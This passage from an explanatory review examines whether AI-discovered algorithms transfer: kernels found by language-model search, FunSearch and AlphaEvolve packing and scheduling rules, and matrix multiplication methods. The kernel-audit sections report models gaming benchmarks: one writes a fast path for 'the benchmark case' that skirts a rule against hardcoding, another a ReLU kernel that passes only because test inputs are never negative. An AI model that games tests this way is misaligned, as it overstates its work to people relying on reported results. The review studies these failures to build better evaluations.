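The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both grow with compute. The second corrected an influential 2020 rule that allocated too much compute to larger models and too little to more text. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small models used to derive the rule.

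These estimates depend on a very long extrapolation, and better-tuned LSTMs could narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier analysis of published models, found that changing exponents had a negligible effect. But Gundlach and colleagues compared the architectures directly. When they varied the difference in exponents by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

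The results are partly encouraging for searches on small models. Autoresearch mostly found the kinds of adjustments that gave nearly constant gains in these experiments, which fits with their success at depth 24. But constant gains are not guaranteed, as the shrinking lead of newer optimizers over AdamW shows. If the gains from small changes continue to overlap, even many of them together may improve a model much less than one new architecture would.

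Finding larger innovations may also be harder for agents. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gain.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme model to show what scale-dependent gains could mean for automated research:

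capability = min(A, T) · T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms have no effect until developers have more compute. The paper suggests another possible explanation for the historical pattern: researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. In that case, agents working with a fixed amount of compute might find more improvements for that scale than the pattern would predict.

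Karpathy expects AI companies to have agents tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger and larger ones, much as funnel selection did in the search that found the Lion optimizer. This would filter out changes that stop working as models grow, but it would also discard those that start to help only at larger sizes. To find the latter, a search would have to train each candidate at several small sizes and also promote those that improve fastest with compute. That takes more runs per candidate, and noise in small runs could easily hide differences in how fast candidates improve.

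## Do discovered GPU and TPU kernels stay fast on other inputs and chips?

Most discovered kernels keep at least part of their speedup on inputs that the search never timed, but a large minority do not. In an audit of 53 winning kernels, 37 were still at least 5% faster than their starting versions on a setting hidden from the search. Moving a kernel to another chip is riskier, because its advantage over standard software often shrinks or disappears. But a new search takes only hours or days, so a team can retune a kernel for each input size or chip that matters.

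### Why the best kernel depends on size and chip

Suppose a kernel multiplies a matrix with M rows and K columns by one with K rows and N columns. It computes the result in tiles of m by n entries. For each tile, it reads m rows of the first matrix and n columns of the second from the chip's main memory, or K · (m + n) numbers. There are (M/m) · (N/n) tiles, so in total

numbers read = M · N · K · (1/m + 1/n)

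Larger tiles therefore reduce data movement. But a tile's data must fit in the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units, and there must be enough tiles to keep the whole chip in use.

*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) tested kernel-writing language models on problem sizes that show how these aims conflict. One problem has M = 2,048, K = 8,192 and N = 4,096. Tiles of 128 by 128 divide its result into 512 pieces, enough to occupy the 108 processors of an Nvidia A100. With tiles of 32 by 32, the kernel would read four times as much data. A smaller problem has M = 128, K = 512 and N = 256. Tiles of 128 by 128 divide its result into only two pieces and leave 106 processors idle. Tiles of 32 by 32 give 32 pieces, so a kernel with fixed tiles can't suit both problems.

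The best tile also depends on the chip. Chips differ in the number of processors, the amount of fast memory and the block shapes that their matrix units handle best. A common estimate of what a chip can achieve, called the roofline, is

highest possible speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

When the second term is smaller, faster arithmetic doesn't help, which is why a gain on small problems can vanish on large ones.

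### AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing tiles

Engineers usually choose tile sizes with an automatic tuner or a hand-written heuristic. The tuner times many options, but it has to start again whenever the matrix shapes change. A heuristic chooses a tile size for any shape, but writing a good one can take months. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write the heuristic for an important matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, Google's family of language models.

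The researchers collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users needed and split them in half. The search timed its candidates on one half, using real TPUs, and the other half was kept to test whether the resulting heuristic worked on new shapes. AlphaEvolve could change only the tile sizes, not the calculation, so no candidate could make the kernel produce a wrong result.

With the new heuristic, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' version, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. Together, these figures show how much of the training time the kernel used. If its share was f, and it now needs 1/1.23 of its earlier time, then

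f · (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, so f ≈ 0.05

The kernel therefore took about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version could have saved only that much. This estimate is rough because the 1% saving is rounded. A true saving of 0.5% to 1.5% would mean the kernel took about 3% to 8% of training time.

The test on new shapes and Google's use of the heuristic in production both suggest that the gain is general. But the white paper gives only an average speedup, with no separate figure for the unseen half of the shapes. It also doesn't say whether Google measured the 1% saving or calculated it from the kernel's speed. The unseen shapes came from the same users as the others, so the test doesn't show how well the heuristic would work on a new generation of TPUs.

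AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention step of a Transformer, by 32% in one configuration of one model, which Google runs on GPUs to answer requests at large scale. It edited code that a compiler had already generated and optimized, and it made the steps before and after the kernel 15% faster. AlphaEvolve checked each edit on random inputs, and experts confirmed that the final code was correct for all inputs. Novikov and colleagues do not report timings for other configurations or GPUs. For a model that runs constantly in one configuration, the speedup can be worth the effort even if it does not carry over to other configurations or GPUs.

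### An audit with hidden settings

Gallego tested transfer by hiding one setting of each task from the search. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote kernels for 22 tasks, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. The kernels were in Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs, and ran on an M1 Pro chip.

In each run, a model received a working kernel and had 10 to 15 rounds to improve it. After each round, the model saw whether the kernel was correct and how fast it ran on the measured settings, usually three per task. The loop kept a new kernel only if it scored higher. The score was the geometric mean, across these settings, of the fraction of the roofline the kernel reached, or zero if any output was wrong.

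Gallego timed the hidden setting once, after the search had ended. This setting could be a new problem size, a different prime number for the arithmetic, or less evenly distributed data. The instructions for the cryptographic tasks told the models to treat such values as inputs that could change, and nobody asked the models to exploit the test.

Of 65 completed runs, 53 produced a kernel at least 5% faster than the starting version on the measured settings. On the hidden setting, 16 of these 53 fell short of a 5% gain:

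- 2 gave wrong results
- 2 ran at about a quarter and a third of the starting kernel's speed
- 8 were 3% to 12% slower than the starting kernel
- 4 were about as fast as the starting kernel

So most of the failures lost their gain but did little further harm. The table lists the causes of failure with one example of each, and gives speedups relative to the starting version.

| Cause | Failures | Example | Speedup, measured settings | Speedup, hidden setting |
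|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model optimized only the case that the measured settings use | 9 | Sumcheck, Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Code that never ran during the search contained an error | 2 | Table lookup proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Wrong result |
| The method suited only the measured data or sizes | 3 | Sorting points into buckets, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| The hidden setting left no room for improvement | 2 | Number-theoretic transform, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40 | 1.01 |

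### How the kernels failed

Sumcheck, a procedure used in cryptographic proofs, has a step that multiplies d numbers together at each of many points and adds up the products. All the measured settings had d = 2, while the hidden one had d = 3 and a different prime. In the fourth round, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a separate, very efficient code path for d = 2, which it called "the benchmark case" in its explanation. Every other value of d went through a general loop, and making that loop faster would not have improved the measured results.

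The instructions had forbidden building such values into the kernel as constants. The kernel technically met this rule because it read d from its input and then checked whether d was 2. When Gallego repeated the run, the new kernel treated all values of d alike but had faster multiplication only for the prime in the measured settings. It was 5.3 times as fast as the starting version on those settings and 0.89 times as fast on the hidden setting. Both kernels were specialized for the measured settings, which suggests that the test setup was at fault rather than one unlucky choice by the model.

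However, the speed did not depend on such specialization. GPT-5.5's sumcheck kernel was faster on both the measured settings (a 10.1x speedup) and the hidden one (4.28x).

Some kernels specialized to the measured settings even though their code never checked which setting it was running. In a task on multiplication in binary fields, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared subroutine so that each thread used a small table of 16 values. The measured settings need 3 copies of the subroutine per thread, and there the kernel ran 2.1 times as fast as the baseline. The hidden setting needs 15 copies, whose tables no longer fit in the registers, the chip's fastest memory, and the kernel ran only 0.34 times as fast as the baseline. Reading the code would probably not reveal this problem, because it appears only when the larger calculation runs.

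Both kernels that gave wrong results contained an error in code that had never run. In the table lookup task, Gemini wrote code for the second prime but used a slightly wrong constant. GPT-5.5 wrote the same code with the right constant, and its kernel transferred well, with speedups of 46.0 and 27.2. In a statistics task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote versions for problems of dimension 8, 16 and 32 and sent all other problems to the version for 32, which gave wrong results on the hidden problem of dimension 24.

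The bucket task shows how a kernel's speed can depend on its input data. Gemini's kernel assigned each bucket to one thread, which is efficient when the points are spread evenly across buckets. In the hidden data, one bucket received about 38% of the points, so one thread had to do much of the work while others waited.

The last two failures involved no shortcut. In one, a simulation of sound waves, Claude Opus 4.7 had found a faster way to do the arithmetic on a small grid. On the hidden grid, the old and new kernels both ran at 97% of the limit set by memory bandwidth.

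### The 37 kernels that transferred

Four of the 37 successes are doubtful because three task descriptions named the hidden setting by mistake, and the four winning kernels contained special code for it. Gallego reran those three tasks with all three models, with and without the hint. Without the hint, 8 of 9 kernels passed the hidden test, compared with 7 of 9 with it. Of the four model-task pairs that had produced the doubtful kernels, three still passed without the hint. In the fourth, GPT-5.5's speedup on the hidden setting fell from 2.31 to 0.68. The mistake had made at least one failure look like a success, but it probably had little effect on the overall results.

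Another 19 of the successes came from the cryptographic tasks. In 9 of them, the speedup was at least as large on the hidden setting as on the measured ones. For example, Claude Opus 4.7's kernel for a calculation on elliptic curves had a speedup of 2.70 on the measured settings and 2.71 on the hidden one. It read the prime from its input and used the same code for every prime. In the other 10, the speedup shrank on the hidden setting. Claude Opus 4.7's table lookup kernel fell from 44.0 to 4.80 and its bucket kernel from 8.36 to 1.18, and both still counted as successes despite losing most of their gain.

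The overall failure rate of 30% is uncertain. Even if the results for the 53 kernels were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 44%, and they were not independent because the models worked on the same tasks. The rate could also be lower in ordinary use, since Gallego designed many of the hidden settings to expose likely shortcuts. The breakdown by cause is even less certain, because a language model assigned the causes and a second one agreed on 15 of the 21 kernels it checked. Three measured settings were also far too few for the feedback bound from the second section to rule out inflated scores.

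The audit also shows that hidden tests need to measure speed as well as correctness, because a test of correctness alone would have caught only 2 of the 16 failures. The choice of hidden sizes matters too. In two physics simulations, GPT-5.5 wrote special code for grids whose widths were powers of two, such as 256 and 1,024. The hidden widths of 192 and 1,536 exposed this, but a hidden width of 512 might not have.

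### Is it a failure to work well on only one shape?

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana AI used an evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia's H100 GPU. They timed the candidates in each search on one input shape, then timed the winners on others. Kernels for layer normalization and for a small linear layer with ReLU did worse on the new shapes, but a kernel for a ResNet block, a more complex task, kept its advantage. They conclude that improving performance across the whole range of input shapes remains a challenge.

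They also found that telling the language models the input shape could lead to faster kernels. Some of the speed may come from fitting the code to the shape. If so, searching for kernels that perform equally well on every shape would mean losing some of that speed.

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) defends this kind of specialization. In one example, a kernel written by GPT-5.5 combines six operations of an image network and runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks. The kernel loops over 64 channels, the number in the test network. Because the compiler knows this number at compile time, it can write out all 64 steps without a loop and keep the intermediate values in registers. It could do neither with a variable number of channels, and much of the gain would be lost. The researchers argue that human kernel engineers would specialize in the same way,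 and that testing on other shapes would measure robustness instead of the quality of the optimization.

A revised version of KernelBench is meant to rule out kernels that depend on the values of their inputs. The original benchmark uses random test inputs between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that recognized the test shape and returned its input unchanged, which was correct only because no test value was negative. The kernel appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. The revised benchmark keeps the original shapes but also tests inputs that are three times as large, a hundred times smaller or negative.

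Even with these tests, it can be hard to tell a shortcut from an optimization. The researchers had two language models check 453 kernels that passed the new tests and ran faster than PyTorch, and both flagged the same six. The researchers reviewed those six and accepted two as ordinary shape specialization, including the one with 64 channels. The other four used real shortcuts. One calculated running products and stopped as soon as a product reached zero, which happened early in every row of the test data.

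Gallego's audit and *KernelBench-Verified* seem to disagree because they judge kernels against different requirements. Gallego's cryptographic tasks required kernels that work with changing settings, so a kernel that is fast on only some of them does not meet the requirement. KernelBench specifies one shape. Both situations occur in practice, since the width of a trained model's layers is fixed, but the number of requests it processes together and the length of their texts often change.

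A specialized kernel is also safe to use if the program checks the shape first and calls the standard kernel for any other shape. This keeps the speedup on the chosen shape and loses almost nothing on the others. If the sumcheck program had kept the starting kernel for d = 3, its speedup there would have been about 1 instead of 0.90. Without such a check, a specialized kernel can return a wrong result without warning. For example, the kernel with 64 channels would ignore any further channels in a larger network.

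AlphaEvolve's tiling heuristic avoids the choice between the two. It picks specialized tiles for each shape, but the rule that picks them is general.

### Moving kernels between chips

The most direct evidence on portability comes from *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested five methods of writing kernels with language models on 176 tasks, then timed the correct kernels on six Nvidia GPUs. PyTorch was also timed on every GPU, so each speedup compares a kernel with PyTorch on the same chip.

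The ratio of a kernel's highest speedup on any GPU to its lowest had a median of 2.15, a mean of 2.73 and a maximum of 21.4. At the median ratio, a kernel that runs 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch on one GPU may run only 0.7 times as fast as PyTorch on another. The share of correct kernels that were slower than PyTorch ranged from 18% on the A100 to 76% on the L20.

These numbers also depend on how well PyTorch's own code suits each GPU, and a ratio of the best to the worst of six results includes some timing noise. Many of the kernels were not very fast on any GPU, and the median speedup over all GPUs was 1.0008. Wang and colleagues point out that none of the methods took information about the hardware as an input. Their results therefore show that a speedup measured on one GPU poorly predicts the speedup on another, but they don't show how much of its speedup a kernel carefully tuned for one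 chip would lose on another.

Meta searches again for each chip. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes the company's system for writing kernels for its advertising and recommendation models, which run on Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and Meta's own MTIA chips. These chips arrange their memory differently, so their kernels need different tiles and data access patterns. Chips from the same company also differ between generations. Nvidia's Hopper generation added matrix operations for groups of 128 threads and hardware that copies blocks of data in the background, and kernels need a new structure to use them well.

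According to Meta, an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one platform, and new hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months. KernelEvolve instead runs a separate search for each platform, using a loop much like AlphaEvolve's. It scores each candidate kernel by its speed on the chip relative to compiled PyTorch code, and gives incorrect kernels a zero.

The language model that writes the candidate kernels also receives notes on the chip from a document library. These notes matter most for MTIA, because its documentation is private and language models have not seen it in training. They also provide the hardware information that the methods in *KernelBenchX* lacked.

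In one test, the system produced correct kernels for 160 PyTorch operations on each of three platforms, 480 in total. This shows that the method works on different chips, but not that all the kernels are fast. In Meta's selected production examples, speedups over PyTorch ranged from 1.25x to 17x, with the largest for one normalization step on MTIA. Standard software may be less well tuned for a new chip than for an Nvidia GPU, which would make large speedups easier to achieve.

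Searching again can be worthwhile even for fairly modest workloads. Lange and colleagues estimate that their system needed about $5 in model fees and less than two hours on four GPUs per kernel, or at most 8 GPU-hours. Suppose a kernel takes 5% of a program's time and a new search makes it 1.2 times as fast. The program then takes 0.83% less time, so it saves the 8 GPU-hours the search used after about 960 GPU-hours, or five days on eight GPUs.

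The new search can use an ordinary tuner instead of a language model. Redko and colleagues compared language model agents with MetaSchedule, an older tuner that varies a kernel's settings, predicts which variants will be fast and times the most promising ones. On small, unusual input sizes, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in about 70% of cases. The language models tended to choose the same generic settings whatever size the researchers requested, and stating the size had no measurable effect. Lange and colleagues did see a benefit from giving the model the input shape, perhaps because they used different models and search methods. For a kernel that already works and only needs new tile sizes, an ordinary tuner may be the better choice.

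## Do discovered packing and scheduling heuristics work on other workloads?

FunSearch's packing rules clearly beat Best Fit, a standard rule, on the kind of items used in the search. On a broad set of other test problems, Best Fit ranked first overall and one of FunSearch's rules ranked last. AlphaEvolve's rule for placing jobs on machines in Google's data centers is also tailored to one workload, but Google uses it on that workload, where it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

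### Online bin packing

The task is to pack items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and the program has to place each one before the next arrives. First Fit puts an item in the first bin with enough room, while Best Fit puts it in the fullest bin that can hold it.

FunSearch started from Best Fit and evolved the function that scores the bins. The program then puts the item in the bin with the highest score, or in the first of them if several tie. One of the best rules looks only at how much space would be left in the bin:

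| Space left after placing the item | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 21 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| More than 21 | 0.99 |

FunSearch evolved this rule for bins of capacity 150 and items of size 20 to 100. An empty bin is always available and would have at least 50 left, so it scores 0.99. The rule therefore never leaves a gap of 8 to 21. Suppose that items of size 90, 70, 45, 60 and 35 arrive:

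| Item | Best Fit | FunSearch's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Bin 1, 60 left | Bin 1, 60 left |
| 70 | Bin 2, 80 left | Bin 2, 80 left |
| 45 | Bin 1, 15 left | Bin 2, 35 left |
| 60 | Bin 2, 20 left | Bin 1, full |
| 35 | Bin 3, 115 left | Bin 2, full |

Best Fit needs a third bin because it left a gap of 15 in the first, and no item is small enough to fill that gap.

### The original claim

Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran separate searches for two distributions of item sizes. The first search used 20 sequences of 120 items, with every size from 20 to 100 equally likely, as in the public OR-Library benchmark. The second used five sequences of 5,000 items, with sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, a humped curve that resembles many real scheduling workloads. In the second search, the average item size was about 40 and the bins held 100.

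The table shows the percentage by which each rule's bin count exceeded a lower bound on the fewest bins possible when all items are known in advance.

| Test items | First Fit | Best Fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 120 | 6.42 | 5.81 | 5.30 |
| Uniform, 250 | 6.45 | 6.06 | 4.19 |
| Uniform, 500 | 5.74 | 5.37 | 3.11 |
| Uniform, 1,000 | 5.23 | 4.94 | 2.47 |
| Weibull, 5,000 | 4.23 | 3.98 | 0.68 |
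| Weibull, 10,000 | 4.20 | 3.90 | 0.32 |
| Weibull, 100,000 | 4.00 | 3.79 | 0.03 |

Romera-Paredes and colleagues concluded that the rule for uniform items generalizes across problem sizes, meaning numbers of items, and the table supports this. But each rule's tests used the same item distribution and bin capacity as its search.

### A retest on 12 datasets

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared five evolved rules with five hand-designed ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. Three of the evolved rules came from FunSearch. The other two came from *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024), which describes a similar system whose search used five Weibull instances.

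Best Fit ranked first overall and had the best or joint best average on 10 of the 12 datasets. The evolved rules varied widely:

| Rule | Source | Items used in the search | Result on the 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS1 (the rule shown above) | FunSearch | Uniform | Second overall, close to Best Fit on most datasets |
| FS2 | FunSearch | Uniform | Best on one dataset, but poor overall |
| EoC | *Evolution of Heuristics* | Weibull | Fourth overall, best on the one Weibull dataset |
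| EoH | *Evolution of Heuristics* | Weibull | Never best or worst on any dataset |
| FSW | FunSearch | Weibull | Worst on every dataset |

On average, FSW used 113% more bins than the lower bound, while Best Fit used 6% more. But Sim and colleagues confirmed the original claim for items like those used in the search that produced FSW. With 5,000 such items, FSW used 0.69% more bins than the lower bound, and Best Fit used 4.14% more.

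The ranking of the evolved rules also changed. EoH had beaten EoC in the original Weibull tests, but EoC did better in the retest, so a higher score on the search distribution was a poor predictor of which rule would do better elsewhere.

Sim and colleagues then used an evolutionary search to find 900 new sequences, each of which one rule packed into fewer bins than all the others. All the items had sizes between 20 and 100. On the sequences where another rule was best, FS2 came within 1% of that rule in 28% of cases, FS1 in 20% and Best Fit in 12%. On the 12 benchmark datasets, the figures were 27% for FS2, 30% for FS1 and 40% for Best Fit. FunSearch's rules for uniform items thus did better than Best Fit on new sequences of similarly sized items, but lost that lead when the range of sizes changed.

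### Why fixed thresholds tie a rule to one bin size

If the same items and bins are measured in millimeters instead of centimeters, every number becomes ten times as large. Best Fit still makes the same decisions, because it only compares bins with each other. FS1 makes different decisions, because it compares gaps with fixed thresholds of 7 and 21. The bins now hold 1,500 and the smallest item is 200, so no item fits in a gap of 150, but FS1 gives that gap its top score for a loose fit because 150 is more than 21. The thresholds would have to become 70 and 210.

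In very large bins, almost every placement leaves more than 21 units of space, so nearly all bins tie and FS1 behaves like First Fit. This probably explains why it did fairly well on datasets so unlike its own.

FSW has no explicit thresholds, but it has a similar problem. For an item of size s and a bin with b units free, it starts from

(b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

where c is the capacity of an empty bin. If all sizes become ten times as large, the first term grows tenfold, the second stays the same and the third shrinks to a tenth. The balance between the terms changes, although the packing problem has not. FSW then reverses the sign of the score for every bin that the item would not fill exactly, and subtracts from each bin's score that of the bin before it in the list.

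Bin size can't fully explain FSW's failures, because FSW also came last on the benchmark's one Weibull dataset. The bins in that dataset hold 100, as they did in FSW's search, but the distribution has different parameters.

Sim and colleagues tuned the constants in the rules, which changed the average excess across the benchmark by at most 2.5% of its value. They suggest that the rules are too specialized for any tuning to help. But they tuned each rule on the distribution used in its original search, so the experiment does not show whether tuning for a new workload would help.

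### A simpler rule that works as well

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, examined how these rules work. They found that FS1 could be reduced to two steps:

1. If the item would leave at most 7 units free in some bin, use the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, use the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, which may be an empty one.

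This version used exactly as many bins as FS1 on 69% of test instances and differed by less than two bins on the rest.

FSW was much harder to understand, and Herrmann and Pallez had to compare its decisions item by item with those of Worst Fit, which uses the emptiest open bin. Roughly, FSW fills a bin exactly if it can. Otherwise it uses the emptiest open bin that would have more than about 20 units left, and if there is none, it opens a new bin. The number 20 does not appear in its code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had presented readable programs as an advantage of FunSearch, but in this case reading the code was not enough to understand what it does.

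Both rules rely on two conditions. First, small items have to be rare, so that small gaps are worth avoiding. In the Weibull data, only about 8% of items are smaller than 20. Second, many items have to arrive, so that the bins left open eventually fill up. With fewer than 90 uniform items, Best Fit did better than FS1 on average. For example, if only two items arrive, of sizes 90 and 45, Best Fit uses one bin and FS1 uses two.

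Herrmann and Pallez turned the shared strategy into a family of rules with two adjustable thresholds, a for the largest acceptable tight fit and b for the smallest acceptable loose one. The rule with a = 5 and b = 24 used 0.7% fewer bins than FS1 on the uniform items. The rule with a = 1 and b = 21 practically tied with FSW on the Weibull items, doing 0.1% better. When they chose new thresholds for several other uniform and Weibull distributions, the best of their rules beat Best Fit and all the evolved rules they tested. So the strategy transferred, within limits, once they replaced its fixed constants with adjustable thresholds.

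All their experiments, including the tuning, would run in minutes on a laptop. They concede, however, that knowing a better rule than Best Fit existed may have helped them find it. FunSearch's results gave them that knowledge and the examples to study.

They also say they know of no earlier research on uniform items with a minimum size above zero, but Özcan and Parkes (2011), in *Policy Matrix Evolution for Generation of Heuristics*, had already used a genetic algorithm to beat Best Fit on such items. Their rules were tables with a separate score for each combination of item size and free space. Asta, Özcan and Parkes (2016), in *CHAMP*, then applied the method to the distribution that FunSearch later used, with item sizes from 20 to 100 and bins of 150. Their rule filled bins to 97.88% on average, compared with 95.82% for Best Fit, which means about 2.1% fewer bins. FunSearch's saving on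 1,000 items was about 2.4%. The two figures come from sequences of different lengths, so they don't show which rule is better, but an older kind of search had evidently found a similar gain without a language model.

### AlphaEvolve's rule for data centers

Assigning jobs to machines is a form of bin packing with two kinds of capacity, processing power and memory. If a machine runs out of one, what remains of the other is stranded, meaning no further job can use it. Google's scheduler, Borg, first determines which machines can run a job, then ranks those machines using a scoring rule and other objectives.

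Novikov and colleagues had an early version of AlphaEvolve improve the scoring rule that Google was already using. The result is

score = −(p + m + m/p + p/m)

where p is the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and m is the same ratio for memory. Suppose that a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Free capacity | p | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
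| 4 cores, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 4 cores, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |
| 20 cores, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The second machine scores worst. It would be left with 2 cores and 56 gigabytes, so much of its memory could be stranded. The other two would keep the same ratio of cores to memory as before. Of these, the rule ranks the emptier machine higher, whereas a rule like Best Fit would rank the fuller one higher.

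AlphaEvolve's candidate rules were tested in a simulator of Google's data centers, using past snapshots of jobs and machines. Novikov and colleagues then tested the best one on more recent snapshots that the search had not used, and it beat the rule then in production. Google deployed it across all its data centers, and measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator's results. The white paper of May 2025 reports that the new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise have been stranded.

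This is stronger evidence than most discoveries have, because the baseline was a rule in real use, the test data were newer than the search data, and the final measurement came from the target task. But it covers only one company, and Novikov and colleagues describe the discovered rule as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity.

The formula should still transfer better than FunSearch's packing rules in one respect. It uses only ratios, so doubling the size of every job and machine doesn't change the scores. But its equal weighting of the four terms may not suit another company, since the best balance could depend on that company's mix of jobs.

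### When the workload matches, and when it drifts

Best Fit's first place in the retest matters most to the few users whose work resembles the whole benchmark. Burke, Hyde and colleagues (2007), in *Automatic heuristic generation with genetic programming*, pointed out that a real user's items often all come from one distribution. They found that evolved packing rules could do reasonably well on many kinds of problem or very well on one, depending on the training instances. A company that packs millions of items like those in FunSearch's Weibull data would do much better with FSW than with Best Fit, even though FSW came last on all 12 datasets.

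FS1 can perform worse than Best Fit if the workload changes. Suppose a company uses FS1 with bins of capacity 150, and its customers switch to items of size 10. Best Fit packs 15 items in each bin. FS1 stops at 12, because a thirteenth would leave a gap of 20, so it uses 25% more bins, and no error message would alert the company.

Best Fit offers some protection against such surprises because it has a performance guarantee, which FunSearch's rules came without. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) states that if items arrive in random order, Best Fit's expected number of bins is at most 1.7 times the optimum, whatever the items' sizes. The paper also reports inputs, found with FunSearch's help, for which the ratio approaches 1.5, so even Best Fit can do badly.

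A program can check the input shape before it runs a specialized kernel, but it can detect a change in workload only after many items have arrived. A company could replay recent items through both its specialized rule and Best Fit, and switch to Best Fit if the specialized rule performs worse. This needs little computation, because packing an item takes only a simple calculation for each open bin.

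Asta and colleagues argue that a system should be able to retune its rules cheaply when the workload changes, without hiring an expert. Two thresholds are easy to retune. Another option is to search for a new rule. Sim and colleagues estimate that repeating a FunSearch experiment would cost $800 to $1,400, which is a lot for a small packing problem but very little compared with the value of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

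Workload drift at Google would probably do limited damage. Borg checks which machines can run a job before the rule ranks them, so an outdated rule could strand more resources but could not send a job to a machine without room for it.

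## How general are discovered algorithms that come with a proof?

A proof of correctness covers every input of the kind it describes, including sizes the search never tried. It doesn't extend to other kinds of arithmetic or guarantee speed. AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve found provably correct ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, but the main numerical libraries still use the ordinary method. AlphaDev's sorting routines entered a C++ standard library, with speed gains of up to 70% on five items but only about 1.7% on very long lists.

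### Matrix multiplication as a search problem

Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications, two for each number in the result. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

p₁ = a₁₁ · (b₁₂ − b₂₂)

p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) · b₂₂

p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) · b₁₁

p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂) · (b₂₁ + b₂₂)

p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂) · (b₁₁ + b₂₂)

p₆ = a₂₂ · (b₂₁ − b₁₁)

p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁) · (b₁₁ + b₁₂)

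The four numbers in the result are then

c₁₁ = p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆

c₁₂ = p₁ + p₂

c₂₁ = p₃ + p₆

c₂₂ = p₅ + p₁ − p₃ + p₇

For example, p₁ + p₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, which leaves the correct value of c₁₂.

Each multiplication in such a method takes a weighted sum of entries of A times a weighted sum of entries of B, then adds the product to entries of C with further weights. Let T(i, j, k) be 1 if the i-th entry of A times the j-th entry of B belongs in the k-th entry of C, and 0 if it doesn't. A method with r multiplications is correct if

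T(i, j, k) = Σₛ uₛ(i) · vₛ(j) · wₛ(k), with s running from 1 to r

for every i, j and k, where uₛ, vₛ and wₛ are the weights in multiplication s. Mathematicians call the array T a tensor and the sum a tensor decomposition. Finding a method with fewer multiplications means finding a decomposition with fewer terms.

This gives 64 equations for 2-by-2 matrices and 16³ = 4,096 for 4-by-4 matrices. A computer can check them all exactly in a moment. The entries of A and B don't appear in the equations, so passing the check proves the algorithm correct for every pair of matrices. A packing heuristic has no such check, because how well it performs depends on which items arrive.

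### Why 47 multiplications work only modulo 2

In 2022 DeepMind published AlphaTensor, a reinforcement learning system that treats tensor decomposition as a game. Each move subtracts one term from the tensor, and the goal is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible.

Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 7 · 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method with 47, but only for arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0.

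The equations are easier to satisfy modulo 2, because the two sides only have to be both even or both odd. For example, (a + b)² equals a² + b² modulo 2, because the extra 2ab from ordinary arithmetic is even and counts as zero. AlphaTensor's method would therefore give wrong results on ordinary numbers. Arithmetic modulo 2 is useful in cryptography and error-correcting codes, but neural networks don't use it for matrix multiplication.

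### 48 multiplications for other number systems

In 2025 AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a method for multiplying complex matrices with 48 scalar multiplications. Novikov and colleagues describe this as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in that setting in 56 years. They also improved the best known methods for 13 other matrix multiplication problems.

Real numbers are a special case of complex numbers, so the method also gives correct results for real matrices. But some of its weights are imaginary, and one complex multiplication takes three or four real ones, so on real matrices it could easily take more computation than Strassen's method.

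Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the imaginary weights. They used the fact that, for any invertible matrices U, V and W,

(U⁻¹AV) · (V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹ · (AB) · W

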